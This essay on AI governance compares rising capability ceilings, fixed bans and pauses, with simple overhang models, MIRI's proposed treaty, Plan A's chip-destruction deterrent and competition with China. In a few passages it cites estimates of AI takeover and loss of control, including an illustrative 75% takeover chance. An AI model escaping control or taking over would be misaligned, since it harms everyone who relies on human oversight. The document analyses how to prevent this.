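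Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could generally start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency stepped in. Since 2016, the agency has had to reach a decision on a chemical's risks before production starts, and most of its reviews have taken longer than 90 days.

Suppose that the responsible body fails to decide on time. Let p be the probability that the next level is unsafe, H the harm if it is, and D the cost of delaying a safe increase. Keeping the limit where it is does less damage on average when

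p × H > (1 − p) × D

If p is 5%, this holds when the harm would be more than 19 times as bad as the delay. Anyone who thinks the next level could lead to a loss of control over AI will think that condition is easily met. Someone who expects large medical benefits from better models and, at worst, a few more cyberattacks may not.

The default also changes what companies lobby for. If the ceiling rises automatically, they benefit from a regulator too weak to object in time. If it stays fixed until the regulator approves an increase, they have a reason to want a regulator with enough staff and good tests, but they also have a reason to want a lenient one.

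A law could use both defaults. Up to the level of the best model that anyone can download, the ceiling could rise unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 days, because keeping companies below that level would achieve little. Above that level, the ceiling would stay in place until the regulator approved the next step. The regulator would have to decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons. If it refused, it would also have to state what evidence would change its mind, so that developers knew what to work on and a court could tell if the regulator later ignored that evidence.

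## Is a rising ceiling more stable than a ban or a pause?

A limit on AI is stable if the companies and governments it binds would rather keep it than break it. That becomes less likely as the limit falls further behind what developers could build without it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes this situation as an overhang, meaning that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules let them. A ban or a pause holds back the whole overhang, while a rising ceiling releases part of it at each step.

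### A simple model of the gap

Let A(t) be the capability a developer could reach at time t, and L(t) the permitted level. The overhang is then

gap = A(t) − L(t)

and it roughly measures the temptation to defect. Until recently, the best ECI score was rising by about 14 points a year. As an illustration, suppose that A keeps growing at that rate and that the limit starts at today's best score. After two years, the gap is 28 points under a fixed limit and 14 under a limit that rises by 7 points a year.

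A developer gains by cheating if

value of one point × gap > chance of getting caught × penalty

If a point is worth 1 unit, the chance of getting caught is 90% and the penalty is 20 units (all invented numbers), cheating becomes worthwhile once the gap exceeds 18 points. That happens after 15 months under the fixed limit and after 31 months under the rising one. The rising ceiling lasts about twice as long, but it eventually fails too, because the gap still grows by 7 points a year. The gap stops growing only if the limit rises as fast as A does. Drafters who want the limit to rise more slowly than A need penalties or inspections that get stronger over time.

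Recent progress has been faster than 14 points a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report on Anthropic that AI alone now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. If A grew by 28 points a year, the two-year gap would be 56 points under the fixed limit and 42 under the rising one, so the rising limit would remove a quarter of the gap instead of half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, raising the limit by 7 points a year would do little to reduce the temptation.

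The model has so far assumed that A grows at the same rate whatever the limit is. In reality, a limit that also covers internal use would slow research, because companies would have to do it with weaker models. Under a fixed limit, the AI help available to researchers stays at today's level. Under a rising one it improves every year, so A accelerates. If each extra point of permitted capability adds k points a year to the growth of A, and the limit rises by r points a year, then

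gap under rising limit − gap under fixed limit = r × t × (k × t/2 − 1)

The rising limit has the smaller gap only for the first 2/k years. One version of the same forecast allows a very rough estimate of k. It assumes that AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. From a base of 14 points a year, progress would then increase from about 17 to 24 points a year while scores rise by about 10 points, so k is about 0.7. At that value, the rising limit would have the larger gap after about three years. A law could avoid this by setting a lower limit for the models companies use for research than for the models they sell.

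Researchers disagree about how much a limit on compute would slow A. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements in LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If he is right, the gap would keep growing under a compute cap almost as fast as before.

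### What builds up behind the limit

Almost every proposal for slowing AI leaves an overhang, according to Larsen and colleagues, but what builds up depends on the design:

| Design | What builds up | What it takes to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining loss | Better algorithms that companies have found but may not use | A new training run |
| Cap on compute for research | Chips that serve customers or safety research | Moving the chips back to capabilities research |
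| Waiting period | Finished models that may not yet do AI research | Putting the models to work |

A company could deploy its finished models the same day, while a new training run might take months. Unused algorithms can also leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers. A limit on loss leaves a somewhat smaller overhang than a cap on general capability, since companies can still improve their models after pretraining.

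Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. They add that developers may never rush through the overhang if the limit lasts or the authorities lift it gradually.

Suppose a dangerous capability lies 30 points above today's best model. Developers advance by 14 points a year without a limit. If a limit collapses, they advance by 56 points a year while they catch up, a rate invented for this example.

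| Limit | Dangerous level reached after | Time spent on the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 months | 9 months |
| Fixed, collapses after two years | 30 months | 2 months |
| Rises by 7 a year, collapses after two years | 27 months | 2 months |
| Fixed for two years, then rises by 14 a year | 50 months | 9 months |
| Rises by 7 a year and holds | 51 months | 17 months |
| Fixed and holds | Never | – |

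If both limits collapse, the fixed one will have caused a longer delay. The rising ceiling is better only if it is more likely to survive or makes a gradual exit easier. A two-year pause followed by a gradual exit produces about the same total delay as the slow ceiling, but leaves less time near the dangerous level.

Whether a collapse does net harm depends on when extra time is most useful. Amodei thinks extra time is already useful, because today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who expects the important safety work to need much stronger models would care more about the last 10 points and find either collapse worse than no limit.

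Progress does not always catch up after an interruption. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks at the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and which rose little until 1963. It then rose extremely fast for two years, without quite reaching the earlier trend, before stalling again. That looks like an overhang, because engines were the most important input and could improve while nobody was setting records. After another interruption, the record only resumed its old rate of growth. AI probably resembles the first case more closely, because research and chip production would continue under most limits.

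### Halt, pause or pace

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes stopping the advance of AI capabilities altogether, possibly for decades. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit when MIRI proposed it, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous.

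Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 such chips would need about 18 days for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and five years for one of 10^24. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could match the result of a 10^24 FLOP run done today in less than seven months.

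MIRI's agreement would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI. Without this restriction, Scher and colleagues expect the smallest group of chips that inspectors must find to shrink threefold a year, until home computers become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps, since by one estimate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold by itself. They think verification is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

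The parties could change the thresholds, but no rule would raise them. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had a multi-year record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to take over. Scher and colleagues leave these conditions open to debate, so the limit is a fixed prohibition rather than a milestone rule. They accept that the United States would lose its lead and the world would go without some useful AI, because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

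The AI Futures Project would begin with a pause and then negotiate. Lifland would accept either MIRI's agreement or Plan A, the slow joint advance to superintelligence in 2040. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China too. This became more urgent with the group's November forecast, and all its forecasters now think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

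Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe development was impossible. Lifland disagrees most with the claim that developers can build powerful AI safely, because he expects alignment to take many years.

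Leicht considers a pause a blunder because development would resume later from a worse position. But he thinks people who want AI to advance should support pacing. Their worst case is a crackdown in which the government comes close to nationalising AI or deciding who may use it. This crackdown is most likely if progress frightens politicians who have no better tool ready. They might shut down a laboratory or two, or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is forbidden.

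*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up a similar view in the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, has a very mild slowdown in mind. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as wanting it to be temporary, with progress "still much faster than even today's rate". A ceiling like that would rise faster than models improve now, so it would bind only if progress kept accelerating. A ceiling that rose by 7 points a year would bind almost at once.

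Some people reject the whole idea. A commenter quoted in the same post compares a slowdown to telling children on 19 December to wait until February for Christmas, which "is not going to fly with the kids." China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that he is "increasingly skeptical that this is the right discussion we should be having". His blog had earlier published an argument by the writer Ramez Naam that no intelligence explosion is imminent. If Naam is right, A will grow slowly and a ceiling will be easier to keep, but there will be less reason to have one. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, another essay on Smith's blog, warns that "slowing down AI progress should not be taken lightly".

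### Racing to the next limit

Companies would probably hurry to reach each new limit, much as navies built cruisers right up to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. In the example of a ceiling that rises 7 points a year, the overhang after one year would already let a company jump 5 points on the day the law permits. But arriving early brings little advantage if the company must then wait. The schedule still sets the pace, and several companies may reach each level together.

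The greater danger is what companies do while they wait for the ceiling to rise. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would give companies time to find better training methods. They may also skimp on testing to release a new model on the first permitted day. Smaller steps would reduce the reward for being first, and inspectors could require companies to finish testing before the ceiling rises. Neither measure would reduce the number of methods that companies have found but not yet used, so the ceiling would still need limits on research.

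Critics can also argue that every rise makes the next one easier to demand. The history of American limits on computer exports supports this argument, since presidents raised those limits repeatedly, often on weak evidence. After a ceiling has risen on schedule three times, companies will have planned for a fourth rise and will treat a delay as a broken promise. A fixed ban avoids that expectation, but the pressure to lift it grows as the gap widens between what it allows and what companies could build.

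Small steps can also lead to stricter limits. MIRI's plan would begin with transparency and confidence-building between governments and work up to the full agreement. Scher and colleagues think this gradual approach better resembles the history of arms control. The Montreal Protocol also became stricter in steps, but AI companies have less to gain from tighter limits than chemical companies did. The same pattern is therefore unlikely without some other pressure, such as a serious accident.

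### Is a ban easier to enforce?

A complete halt is simpler to order and to check than a rising ceiling. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve customers and to leave the rest idle. Companies could not train frontier models at all, so an auditor would not have to decide which training runs were small enough to allow. Companies might still prepare training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

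A halt becomes less simple the longer it lasts. MIRI's ban permits some training, so it needs approved methods, monitored sites and a definition of forbidden research. The amount of hardware needed to do harm also shrinks every year, unless the research restrictions work. A rising ceiling needs difficult measurements from the start, but it leaves researchers and companies with permitted work, so they have less reason to move to a country outside the agreement.

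A pause and a rising ceiling can be combined. The pause could stop capabilities from advancing while governments built the inspections that a ceiling needs, which is roughly how Lifland and colleagues would use it. It would help to write the rule for resuming before the pause began, because the pause could otherwise end in the sudden race shown in the example.

### Competition with China

A limit on American companies can't hold for long if developers elsewhere overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

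At 14 points a year, a six-month lead equals 7 ECI points. If China kept advancing at that pace, it would close the gap in six months under a fixed American limit, and in a year under a limit that rose by 7 points a year. But Chinese developers learn from American models, by training on their answers or stealing the methods behind them. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, a share chosen only for illustration, the lead would last one year under the fixed limit and two under the rising one. The actual share is uncertain and could fall as Chinese research improves.

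Theft could end the lead much sooner. According to the November forecast, if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. That weakens Amodei's argument for staying ahead unless companies improve security first, and a slower pace would give them time to do so.

Some writers think the United States could act alone. *America First* argues that "only one country in the world" can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could pace progress on its own. Leicht thinks the American lead is now large enough that Congress or the president may constrain AI without waiting for China. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for preparing even if China will not slow down today, because an agreement may become politically possible or the American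 lead may grow.

A rising ceiling can adapt to foreign progress better than a fixed ban. Lifland and colleagues suggest relaxing an American limit on risk if China accelerates, and tightening it if China regulates too. But the limit then depends on the least careful serious competitor. In their illustrative example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and the best American regime that still stays ahead of China cuts this only to about 40%.

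China may have its own reasons to accept a deal. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls feasibility, especially between countries, the hardest question, but says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

### Plan A's threat to destroy chips

A long slowdown makes the consequences of a collapse worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had made the deal. This objection matters less to someone who already thinks disaster almost certain than to someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion, for whom Plan A could cause an explosion that would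 otherwise not have happened.

The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one way to do this is to give each country control of kill switches on the other's chips. Neither side could then gain much by leaving the deal to race ahead with its new chips.

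Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had proposed a related form of deterrence, in which rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate AI. That threat needs no agreement, whereas Plan A builds the means of destruction into the deal, which should make each side more certain that the other can carry out its threat. MIRI's agreement relies on more familiar measures, starting with diplomacy and sanctions before escalating to disruption of the forbidden project.

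Destroying chips removes only part of the overhang. If the stock of chips doubled every year for five years, 97% of it would date from after the deal, and destroying that part would undo most of the growth in hardware. But nobody can destroy a published algorithm, and if algorithms also became 32 times as efficient in those five years, the remaining chips could do as much as the full stock could have done with the old algorithms. Plan A reduces this problem by relying more on additional chips than on better algorithms.

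The threat may also become less believable over time. In the scenario, AI does most of the work in the American economy by the late 2030s, so losing the new chips would be ruinous. That gives both governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but it also makes each reluctant to punish a small breach, as the European governments were with Iran.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also points out that Plan A describes in detail how governments would see all computing power and hold each other's chips at risk, but gives almost no procedure for making decisions. The threat to its chips could deter a country from leaving the deal, but the two governments would still have to agree on when to raise the ceiling and by how much.
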